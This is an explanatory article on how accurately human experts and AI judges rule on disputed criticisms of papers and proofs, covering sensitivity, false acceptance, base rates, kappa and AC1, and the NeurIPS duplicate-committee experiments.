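# How accurately human judges decide disputed criticisms of technical work

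## What an adjudicator decides and how accuracy is measured

In technical work, adjudication means ruling on whether an objection to a paper, proof or program is right. Much of it happens in peer review, where a typical dispute is small. For example, a reviewer for a machine-learning conference writes that a paper omits an obvious baseline, an existing method that the new one ought to beat. The authors reply that the comparison is in the appendix, but the reviewer maintains the objection. The area chair, who reads the reviews and the reply and recommends a decision, then has to side with the reviewer or the authors.

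In peer review at most venues, authors submit a manuscript, an editor or chair asks a few specialists for written criticism, and the authors respond, with a short rebuttal at a conference and usually with a revised manuscript at a journal. The editor or chairs then decide, which can involve many small rulings on individual criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found about three reviews per paper and nearly nine separate criticisms per review.

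Disputes like the one over the baseline do occur. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a review comment that calls a baseline missing although the reviewed paper reports it. In another comment, a reviewer complains that a technique was "only tested on the Gopher model", a language model apparently unavailable to outsiders. That paper's text refers to an appendix with results on a second model, OPT-6B, and expert annotators marked the comment as a factual error. Song and colleagues note that an area chair cannot reread each paper to check every comment.

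### Three questions in one ruling

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 such criticisms in up to three steps. The scientist first said whether the main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist said whether it touched a significant aspect of the paper. If the point was at least marginally significant, the scientist then said whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

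A chair's ruling usually combines these judgments. If a chair dismisses the complaint about the baseline, an outside observer can't tell from the ruling whether the chair found the comparison in the appendix, thought the baseline too weak to be informative, or was simply annoyed that the reviewer never named the missing method.

Anyone with the paper and enough background can settle the factual question of whether the appendix contains the comparison. Competent people can disagree about whether the comparison matters without either being wrong, because the answer depends partly on the venue's standards. The measures below concern only the factual question, since accuracy in the plain sense applies to that one. An objection is valid if its central claim about the work is true, regardless of what the judge decides or how trivial the point is.

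Adjudicators also need a rule for objections that are only partly true. *PaperCritic* (2026), a work on training AI reviewers, rejects the whole objection if it contains a single material false premise or says evidence is absent when the criticized paper already supplies some. Kim and colleagues told their scientists to choose "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt, so that label also covered points that were merely unclear.

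The measured error rate depends a good deal on the convention for what counts as an error. By Kim and colleagues' rule, about 8% of the points from each paper's best-rated human reviewer were not correct, compared with about 21% of those from the worst-rated. Song and colleagues reused the benchmark built from that study but counted only misstatements of what a paper contains, and found an error rate of 2.5% in the natural-science comments.

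### Two rates and a base rate

A judge can err by upholding an invalid objection or rejecting a valid one, so accuracy is measured with two rates. The true acceptance rate, *s*, is the share of valid objections that the judge upholds. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of invalid objections that the judge upholds. Both come from medical testing, where *s* is called sensitivity and 1 − *f* is called specificity.

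Suppose a chair has *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.20, and 100 objections arrive, of which 30 are valid. On average, the chair upholds 25.5 of the valid objections and 14 of the 70 invalid ones, or about 40 in total. The precision of the rulings is the share of upheld objections that are valid, here 65%. The base rate is the share of all objections that are valid, here 30%.

Now keep the chair exactly as careful and let only 10 of the 100 objections be valid. The chair upholds 8.5 valid objections and 18 invalid ones, and precision drops to 32%. Two in three of the upheld objections are wrong, and the chair has not become worse at anything. In general, with base rate *b*,

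precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For this chair, precision passes one half only when more than about 19% of the incoming objections are valid.

Plain accuracy, the share of all rulings that are right, misleads in a different way, because a judge can earn a high score by never reading anything:

| Valid objections per 100 | Precision of the chair's rulings | Chair's accuracy | Accuracy of the best fixed answer |
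|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 80.5% | 90% (reject all) |
| 30 | 65% | 81.5% | 70% (reject all) |
| 92 | 98% | 84.6% | 92% (uphold all) |

In the first and last rows, the fixed answer is right more often than a chair who evaluates each objection. The last row is close to what Kim and colleagues found for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. Objections that authors contest are presumably worse on average, since authors tend to concede the good ones, but it is hard to say how much worse.

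The statistician William Youden proposed Youden's index, *s* − *f*, in 1950 for diagnostic tests. A judge who always gives the same ruling scores zero, because rejecting everything gives *s* = *f* = 0 and upholding everything gives *s* = *f* = 1. A score of zero means that the rulings carry no information about which objections are valid. A negative score means that the judge upholds invalid objections at a higher rate than valid ones. The chair scores 0.65 in every row of the table.

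Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, interpret the index as the fraction of a real difference that remains in the judge's verdicts. From the second row of the table to the first, the number of valid objections falls by 20, while the number of objections the chair upholds falls by 13, from 39.5 to 26.5, so the fraction is 0.65. The index is also the difference between a critic's expected reward for being right and for being wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that an AI system trained on a judge's verdicts gets better if the index is positive and worse if it is negative.

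The choice of measure can change which judge looks best. Collot and colleagues, who use "judge" for AI models as well as human labellers, compare two judges on 1,000 labelled examples, 83 of them safety violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless examples. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher Youden's index, 0.61 to 0.49, even though only 32% of its flags were right.

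Collot and colleagues call the first judge the better one, which is right for their purpose of comparing how often different AI models misbehave, but not necessarily for others. Youden's index gives the two rates equal weight, and *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, a paper on diagnostic testing, notes that this suits cases where both kinds of error are about equally serious. A journal that wants to avoid printing a false result may care more about *s*, while an author whose sound paper is rejected over a false objection will care about *f*. Quoting both rates is safer than relying on their difference.

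### Agreement between judges

Studies of human judges often cannot report *s* and *f* because nobody knows which objections were valid. They instead report how often two judges agree, which is a poor substitute.

Raters who guess can agree with each other as often as careful raters do, so raw agreement is not enough to distinguish them. If two raters each mark 92% of review comments as correct at random, without reading them, they will both say "correct" on 84.6% of the comments (0.92 × 0.92) and both say "incorrect" on 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08), so they will agree about 85% of the time. Two careful raters will also agree about 85% of the time if each is right 92% of the time, on valid and invalid comments alike, and their mistakes are independent. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives the formula for the careful raters' agreement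 as the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong, which here is 0.92² + 0.08².

Chance-corrected agreement is an attempt to do so. Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement *a* and subtracts *e*, the agreement that two raters would reach if they kept their habits of answering but ruled independently of each other:

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

For the raters who read nothing, *a* and *e* are both 0.853, so kappa is zero. For the careful pair, if 92% of the comments are valid, *e* is 0.749 and kappa is 0.41.

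Kappa separates the two pairs, but it also depends on the share of comments that are valid. If half the comments in a batch are valid, the same careful raters' kappa rises to 0.71, though they are no better at the job. In a more extreme example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 cases and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, an older statistic similar to kappa, is slightly below zero.

Gwet's remedy, AC1, keeps the formula but replaces *e*. He assumes that raters know the answer to most items and guess on the rest, choosing either answer with equal probability. The more evenly their answers are split, the more guessing he infers. This makes *e* equal to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "correct" marks.

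By that formula, the imaginary pair of raters who read nothing get an AC1 of 0.83, and the careful pair get 0.80. Because the first pair's answers are so lopsided, the formula implies that at least one rater guessed on only about 29% of the comments, when in fact both guessed on all of them.

Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the rate at which two independent raters with the same habits would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, and it can come close to 1 even when the two sets of ratings are unrelated. Vach and Gerke also object to interpreting AC1 on the usual verbal scale for kappa, where values above 0.80 count as "almost perfect".

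Statisticians have not settled the question. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 as the standard choice. In their data, three raters sorted 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They read the low kappa as an artefact. But one rater put every trial in the same class, while the other two found four and six exceptions. For anyone who needs the exceptions found, a kappa near zero may be fair. The same applies to Gwet's 125 cases, where the two raters never agreed on a negative.

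In adjudication the rare answer is often the one that matters, so a high AC1 alone is not enough to show that rulings are reliable. Kim and colleagues had two scientists judge whether each of 568 comments by human reviewers was correct. The scientists agreed on 84.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. The kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 83% by chance, given how often each scientist called a comment correct.

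Judges can agree because they share a mistake, and correcting for chance does not remove this larger problem. If two chairs both believe, against the venue's rules, that a comparison in the appendix does not count as reported, they will both uphold the objection about the baseline every time, with a perfect kappa. Adding a third chair with the same belief would change neither the ruling nor the level of agreement. Because the error is systematic, a critic who notices it can predict the ruling.

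### Where the truth comes from

To measure *s* and *f*, researchers need a set of objections whose validity was established independently of the judge being tested. They obtain such sets in four ways.

The cleanest way to measure a judge's accuracy is with a hidden answer key, where the judge rules on a question whose answer the experimenters already know. This is how researchers usually score debate, a procedure in which two advocates argue opposite answers. The method works well for short-answer mathematics and multiple-choice tests, but less well for programs. Rad and colleagues point out that test suites are incomplete, so wrong code can pass, and that a checker may fail to recognise a correct solution. A key's reliability also depends on who wrote it. The main drawback is that real disputes seldom resemble exam questions, and there is no answer key for, say, whether a paper's statistical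 test suits its data.

Experimenters can also insert errors into a sound paper and count how many reviewers find. In the best-known case, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, investigators put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers that had already passed review and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The average number of major errors found per paper ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

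Those figures measure finding errors, which is harder than ruling on an error someone else has pointed out. Planted errors supply valid objections, so they can yield *s*, but *f* requires objections known to be false. Objections to anything else in the paper cannot be assumed false, because the original had undiscovered faults of its own. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those authors make by accident.

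The third way is to take real objections and slowly check them against the work afterwards. *ReviewScore* (2025) reconstructs the explicit and implicit premises of each criticism that argues for a conclusion, then rates every premise. A question can also have a hidden premise. Song and colleagues point out that "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper does not test any. They assembled 9,267 labelled comments on 217 papers from three earlier annotation projects, including *ReviewScore*.

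Such checking can settle only what the paper's text can resolve, and even then it is laborious because the evidence may be anywhere in a long paper. Sorting errors of fact from errors of judgment is also uncertain. Two of Song's co-authors independently sorted 178 comments and reached a kappa of 0.70. As some indication of the difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the full paper, rated a comment with a factual error as more doubtful than one without in only 63% to 68% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the labels.

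When a dispute cannot be settled from the text alone, researchers rely on expert consensus. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, two annotators rated each sampled item separately, discussed their differences and used the resulting ratings as the gold standard. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* scores two raters against a designated senior one. Kim and colleagues used one specialist for most papers and added a second for 27 of the 82.

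Expert consensus can be used for questions that no key or appendix covers, and often no other standard is available. But it measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy, so if the experts share a mistake, a judge who ​catches it is marked wrong while one who repeats it scores well.

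## Experts ruling on single criticisms

An expert rules on a criticism by checking it against the passage it concerns. Two experts who do this separately sometimes reach opposite verdicts. One may have made a mistake, or they may be holding the paper to different standards, in which case there may be no correct verdict.

### Where the check goes wrong

Many criticisms have a literal meaning and a looser one, and the verdict can depend on which the expert picks. In Kim and colleagues' collection, a reviewer complained that several figures were "not referred to in the main text". The text cites all six main figures, but both experts marked the complaint correct. Kim and colleagues explain that the reviewer meant that the authors never discuss the figures properly. That reading is generous, since the experts had instructions to choose "not correct" at the slightest doubt. Perhaps neither expert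 looked for the citations.

Confirming that a paper omits something takes time, because the judge has to search all of the material. The manuscripts in that study averaged 8,820 words and typically came with two supplementary files. One AI reviewer complained that a paper on air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models. The expert rejected this by citing the equation and line numbers where the paper corrects for it. A less patient judge would have upheld the complaint, since the bias is real and the complaint sounds informed. Even good reviewers skip some of the material. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had opened the authors' source code, and admitted not doing this regularly because it takes too long.

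An expert may lack the knowledge needed to test a criticism's claim. Kim and colleagues sent each candidate a list of ten papers and asked which they felt qualified to judge, so experts were better matched to papers than at most venues. Even so, one scientist who disclaimed the relevant expertise accepted four AI-written criticisms of a single paper based on how plausible they sounded, commenting on three of them, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

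A judge can also wrongly dismiss a whole criticism because a passage in the paper answers part of it. The best counts of this error come from an AI judge, GPT-5.4, which ruled on the same criticisms as the experts and rejected 41 that both experts had upheld. Kim and colleagues attribute these rejections to the model's habit of treating a partial answer as a complete one. In one case, a reviewer wanted sample sizes reported in a consistent place, and GPT-5.4 replied, in effect, that the paper usually reports them.

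An expert has to turn a mixed impression into a yes or a no. One scientist wrote of a criticism, "it is worth discussing it, I wouldn't say it is correct or incorrect". The form had no option for that answer, and the criticism was recorded as correct.

### How far 45 scientists agreed

The 45 scientists came from 25 institutions. About half were faculty members and nine were doctoral students. They spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models. Criticisms of 27 of the papers received second ratings, which gave 908 pairs. Including second ratings and the time spent reading the papers, each rating took roughly seven minutes on average. The scientists received written guidelines but had no training or calibration session.

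Only criticisms that passed one question went on to the next, so the later rows of this table cover fewer of them:

| Question | Written by | Pairs of ratings | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | humans | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| | all | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significant? | humans | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
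| | all | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | humans | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| | all | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that experts agree well about correctness and only moderately about significance. Raw agreement and AC1 support this, but kappa is slightly higher for significance than for correctness. Significance had three options, which makes chance agreement less likely, and the scientists used them more evenly. The data therefore do not show whether correctness is the more objective question.

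The counts behind the first three rows are easier to interpret than any of the coefficients. The published totals and percentages imply these figures:

| Criticisms | Both said "correct" | Both said "not correct" | Split | If one said "not correct", chance that the other did too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 470 | 11 | 87 | 20% |
| AI-written | 273 | 25 | 42 | 54% |
| All | 743 | 36 | 129 | 36% |

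When one expert marked a human-written criticism "correct", the other usually agreed. When one marked it "not correct", the other did the same only one time in five, compared with about one in ten if the two had been marking independently. The kappa of 0.12 reflects this difference.

The low kappa does not show that the experts were guessing, or how often they were wrong. Agreement data alone are close to useless for estimating how often experts accept an invalid criticism. Suppose every criticism has a true answer, and the two experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The 908 pairs of rulings are then consistent with experts accepting between 92% and 100% of valid criticisms and anywhere from zero to 64% of invalid ones. At one extreme, the experts never accept an invalid criticism, and all 129 splits are valid criticisms that one expert wrongly rejected. At the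 other, they never reject a valid criticism, about 280 of the 908 criticisms are invalid, and both experts accept 116 of those. Shared mistakes would widen the range further.

The kappa could be lower for human-written criticisms than for AI-written ones even if experts judged both kinds equally well. For example, experts might uphold 92% of valid criticisms and 2% of invalid ones, with 1.3% of the human-written criticisms and 7% of the AI-written ones being invalid. Both experts would then be expected to reject 11 human-written criticisms and to split on 83, close to the actual 11 and 87. For AI-written criticisms, the expected numbers would be 25 and 47, and the actual ones were 25 and 42. Under these assumptions, about six in seven of the "not correct" marks on human-written criticisms went to valid criticisms, which is believable because the experts were told to reject at the slightest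 doubt. Other assumptions also fit the data, and human-written criticisms may in fact be harder to judge, since the experts saw them as a plain paragraph but saw AI-written ones in a fixed format with quoted evidence.

The 779 criticisms on which both experts agreed can serve as an answer key for an AI judge. GPT-5.4 rejected 41 of the 743 criticisms that the experts had upheld and accepted 13 of the 36 that they had rejected, which gives a true acceptance rate of about 94% and a false acceptance rate of 36%. The false acceptance rate is based on only 36 criticisms, and the key excludes every criticism that divided the experts, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is.

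### Which criticisms divided them

Kim and colleagues kept both experts' ratings instead of bringing the experts together to settle their differences, so each of the 27 papers appears twice in the results. They treated "experts disagree" as a separate outcome.

The experts disagreed most often about significance, splitting on 298 of the 743 criticisms that both called correct. Their 129 disagreements about correctness are more puzzling, because that question was supposed to be factual. In one case, a reviewer of a paper on a blazar (a galaxy whose jet points towards Earth) objected to how the paper calculated the jet's power. The paper uses a different formula from the one the reviewer attacked, and one expert rejected the criticism. The other gave the reviewer credit for a broader concern, that the paper applied a relation established at low frequencies to a high-frequency measurement. Both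 experts may have understood the paper and disagreed about what the reviewer was claiming.

Experts sometimes agreed even on questions of judgment. One reviewer doubted the practical value of a medical prediction because only 1.7% of its positive results were correct. GPT-5.4 predicted that the experts would disagree, because the paper's limited scope might excuse the figure, but both upheld the criticism. Kim and colleagues suggest that specialists share standards that outsiders do not see.

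Disagreements between experts were hard to predict from the criticism and the paper. AI models were asked to predict which of ten joint outcomes each pair of experts would produce. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 44% of the time, and two others were right about 30% of the time. Always choosing the most common outcome, a disagreement about significance, would have been right 33% of the time.

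### Misinformed review points

*ReviewScore* examines only whether a review point is misinformed. A question is misinformed if the paper already answers it, and a stated weakness is misinformed if it is false or rests on a false premise. Fifteen graduate students in AI spent 244 hours labelling reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. They judged 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions to be misinformed.

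Three students rated each point on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 counted as misinformed. If their scores differed by two or more, each student rechecked their own score without seeing the others' and changed it only to fix a clear mistake. The final label was normally the median, and the group discussed the cases that were still in dispute. Even so, agreement was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, had a median of 0.489 across the five groups of students and ranged from 0.254 to 0.663.

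The students agreed most about questions (a median alpha of 0.554), less about weaknesses with supporting reasons (0.457), and least about bare assertions (0.392), such as a complaint that a paper's findings are "somewhat trivial". Agreement also varied by type of judgment in an earlier exercise, in which three students assessed reviews of ten papers without a fixed rubric. When one student dismissed a review point as out of scope, minor or unclear, the other two usually disagreed, but at least one of them usually agreed when a student said that the reviewer had misread the paper or asked a question it already answers.

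Points that mixed true and false statements were especially hard to judge, because the students had to decide which part mattered most and weighed the parts differently. AI judges agreed more closely with the human labels when each premise was scored separately and an argument counted as misinformed if any premise was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa, for example, rose from 0.12 when it judged whole arguments to 0.40 with premise scoring.

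Most of the disagreement came from students whose own research was far from the paper. The group with the lowest alpha included the student whose research least matched the assigned papers, and the next-lowest group included another poorly matched student. General experience seems to have mattered less. The group with the fewest publications had the second-highest agreement, and the group with the most ranked in the middle.

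The majority can also be wrong. One reviewer of ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, asked whether the model could sample several runs and take the most common action. Two students decided that the paper answered this question and rated the criticism 2. The third rated it 5, and the final label was "misinformed". Two Claude models' judgments matched the third student's. According to their explanations, the paper combines ReAct with a separate method that takes a majority vote, but never takes a vote among ReAct's own runs. If that is accurate, the reviewer's question was fair and the label is wrong.

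The two headline percentages may also be somewhat high. The students chose the papers themselves, and several, including ReAct and the fine-tuning method LoRA, later became famous, which can make a doubt that was reasonable in 2021 look foolish. The students could also read the authors' replies to the reviews, which may have helped them find the relevant passage but gave them one side's case.

### Mathematicians and the same proof

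Mathematics ought to be easier. The whole argument is on the page, and whether it is valid should not depend on taste.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted the proof did not change their minds after seeing a reason that others had given for rejecting it.

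That last result is unusually close to adjudication because the experts were ruling on a specific objection. If the objection was valid, this group upheld it less than half the time. The figure can't be generalized to all mathematicians, because it excludes those who initially rejected the proof, and people who have just given a verdict may be reluctant to change it.

Most of the mathematicians who accepted the proof did not change their minds when shown the step said to be faulty, which suggests that they had not just overlooked it. The confidence gap is consistent with oversight, since a mathematician who rejects a proof can usually point to the faulty step, while one who accepts it has only failed to find one. But Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. On this view, an applied mathematician may see the same gap in the proof as a pure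 mathematician and regard it as harmless.

The philosopher Giaquinto (2016) disputed this in a seminar talk. He argued that the data do not rule out an objective standard of proof, since people who share a standard can still disagree if some of them apply it badly. He did think the study exposed a weakness in the position of the philosopher Jodi Azzouni, who had emphasised how good mathematicians are at agreeing about proofs. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) also finds Azzouni too optimistic, and attributes disagreement to historical changes, differences in competence and plain mistakes.

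Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments, including a visual one and one that relied on a computer. The mathematicians disagreed about whether those two were proofs, but strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They also knew that many colleagues would disagree with them about the unusual arguments. This is strong evidence that they were applying different standards, because someone who had merely overlooked an error would not expect colleagues to disagree.

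The consensus about typical proofs suggests that mathematicians rarely reject a good proof, but it is little evidence of how often they accept a bad one.

One person's standards can also shift. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians were interviewed as they evaluated six arguments that supposedly came from either colleagues or undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author, perhaps because readers trust a colleague to be able to fill a gap but want a student to show the step. The sample is small, but if the effect is general, a ruling on an objection to a proof depends partly on who the judge thinks wrote the proof.

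### Grading proofs written by language models

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked proofs by AI models as correct or incorrect, gave a written reason, and could flag a verdict as uncertain. They flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs, so they evidently felt able to decide almost every case, though this does not show that they decided correctly. After several hundred proofs, the judges also began to see a summary generated by the model o4-mini. Their rate of agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly, so the summaries probably did not sway them towards those verdicts.

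*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares grades from human experts and an automatic grader on 840 solutions by 14 models. The two sets of average grades per model had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Averages hide mistakes on single proofs because grades that are too high cancel out grades that are too low. The paper therefore recommends using the automatic grader in addition to human checking of individual results. It also notes that the grader may catch subtleties that human experts overlook, so human grades are not a perfect standard for judging its accuracy.

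Agreement between two human graders is easier to see in coursework, where the proofs are simpler. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts independently graded 65 answers and gave exactly the same grade to 32.3% of them, which the paper describes as roughly in line with earlier research. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of a solution 86.7% of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to the marking scale, since two graders who find the same gap in a proof can still deduct different numbers of points for it.

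In the teaching-assistant study, the AI grader matched the graduate assistants on 67% of solutions and the undergraduate assistants on 63%. In many of the disagreements, it had correctly found a mistake but graded it more harshly than the humans did, since the rubric left some room to decide whether an error was "major" or "minor". *GTBench* (2026) has a similar case in graph theory. On one topic, human experts and an AI judge disagreed about why AI-written answers were faulty. The experts attributed the errors to hallucination, while the AI judge decided that the model had used the wrong algorithm. Overall, agreement between the AI judge's classifications and those of two of the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64.

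Graders can reduce such differences by fixing the standard in advance. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They had the official marking scheme, broken into criteria with point values, and a reference solution beside each attempt. They graded separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution.

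### Mistakes or different standards

Carelessness is not a good general explanation for disagreement among experts, because a second look would remove most of the disagreement it caused. The *ReviewScore* students took a second look, and their agreement remained moderate. Most of the mathematicians who had accepted the calculus proof kept their verdict after seeing an objection to it.

Lack of knowledge explains more, including the rulings of the students who were far from their own field and of the scientist who accepted four criticisms as "reasonable" or "valid" without knowing the method. An expert who lacks the knowledge will not correct the problem by looking again, so the remedy is a better-matched expert. Since there is a right answer, it makes sense to speak of true and false acceptance rates.

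Different standards are the better explanation when competent people see the same thing and still disagree. The visual proof is the clearest example, and disagreement over whether an error is major or minor is the most common. Different standards may also explain many of the disagreements over "correctness" in the study by Kim and colleagues, because the experts had to decide for themselves how charitably to read a reviewer and how much doubt was too much. In such cases, an error rate is meaningless until someone sets the standard, as the olympiad's marking scheme does.

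The outcome of a joint discussion does not show which of the two explanations is correct. The olympiad graders may have reached a single grade because one of them saw a mistake, because they compromised, or because one deferred to the other. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* observes that a student often will not argue very strongly with a senior member of the profession about whether a proof is valid.

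Sometimes experts disagree about a criticism and nobody can settle the dispute. Shinichi Mochizuki published a long proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Peter Scholze says that it has a gap. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) considers two possible arbiters, a journal and a computer. A journal reviewed and published the proof, but the dispute continued. A computer could check a fully formal version, but writing one would require understanding every detail of the disputed step, which is what the two sides disagree about. Mochizuki relies on his own expertise and that of his closest colleagues, while much of the mathematical world relies on Scholze's.

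## Review committees and the chairs who decide for them

At most conferences, each reviewer writes criticisms and gives the paper an overall score, but nobody votes on individual objections. Reviewers can change their scores after the authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper. The area chair recommends a decision and explains it in a short note. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, senior area chairs compare the recommendations of the area chairs they oversee, and the program chairs, who run the conference, settle the final list of accepted papers.

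A valid objection can be lost at any of these steps. The reviewers may not notice the flaw, or one may notice it but still give the paper a high score, or withdraw the point after a confident reply from the authors. The chair may leave it out of the note, or may mention it and still accept the paper, which is reasonable if the flaw is minor. Invalid objections can also affect the decision. If a reviewer wrongly believes that a baseline is missing and gives a lower score, the average falls, and the chair may reject the paper without anyone having checked the appendix for it.

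### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. Each time, the program chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and the authors answered both sets of reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran the 2014 experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

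| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, the other rejected | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The random baseline for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts 22.7% of papers by lottery, so the two would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%, of them. Kappa, calculated from the counts in the table, is 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

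The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, almost the same as in 2014, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 committees agreed even less on which papers deserved special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

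Many of the split papers were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about the 203 split papers and got feedback on 99. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the chair think that the other committee had been right. If a decision that the chair had marked as easy to reverse counts as agreeing with the opposite decision, the share of papers on which the committees split drops from 23% to 16%.

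For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores, so the other committee decided without a reply from them. This may have affected the results a little.

According to Huang (2026) in *The Review Lottery*, no other conference has run such an experiment. Huang instead estimated the disagreement at ICLR from public scores, fitting a statistical model to 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. The model separated differences in paper quality from differences between reviewers. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper. The two committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year.

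The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Huang compared the model, using four reviewers per committee, with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real ones disagreed on 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. The simulation turns scores into decisions with a fixed cutoff, whereas real chairs are less predictable. Adding randomness to that step raised the simulated figure to 25.7%.

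### Consistency and correctness

All of these figures measure how consistently committees decide about whole papers, not how often anyone ruled correctly on an objection. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to the number of references, and whose decisions would therefore match perfectly but be worthless.

If every paper has a right decision, one of the two committees must be wrong whenever they disagree, so in 2021 the average committee would have been wrong on at least 11.5% of papers. But many papers may not have a right decision. Cortes and Lawrence corrected reviewers' scores for general harshness or leniency, then divided the remaining variation into a part shared by reviewers of the same paper and a part peculiar to each reviewer. The two parts were about equal (1.28 and 1.27). A reviewer's individual opinion can be a mistake, but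 it can also be a legitimate view about what is interesting.

Two committees can also reach different decisions on a paper when they see the same weaknesses but one is more forgiving. Specific objections did cause some of the disagreements, and chairs told Beygelzimer and colleagues of cases in which only one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work.

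The 2021 experiment gives a rough idea of how often such an objection was decisive. If only one committee accepted a paper, the conference accepted it unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The committees split on 203 papers, and the conference rejected only four of them for a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed about whether two more had a fatal flaw, and the conference accepted both on conditions that the committees set together.

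### Which criticisms reach the chair's note

To learn what happened to single objections, someone has to take the reviews apart. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, did this for the 2021 experiment, as groundwork for a reviewers' checklist that they went on to test. They used the 298 papers with public reviews, each with two sets of reviews and two chairs' notes. The conference had accepted all of them, but one committee had voted against about two thirds. (At least one committee accepted 302 papers, and removing the four with fatal flaws leaves 298.)

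Grok 4.5, an AI model, split the reviews and notes into 25,868 claims and grouped those that made the same point into issues. The seven or eight reviewers of a typical paper raised 27 issues between them, and 81% of issues came from only one reviewer. For about a third of reviewers' claims, the other committee raised the same point at some level of detail.

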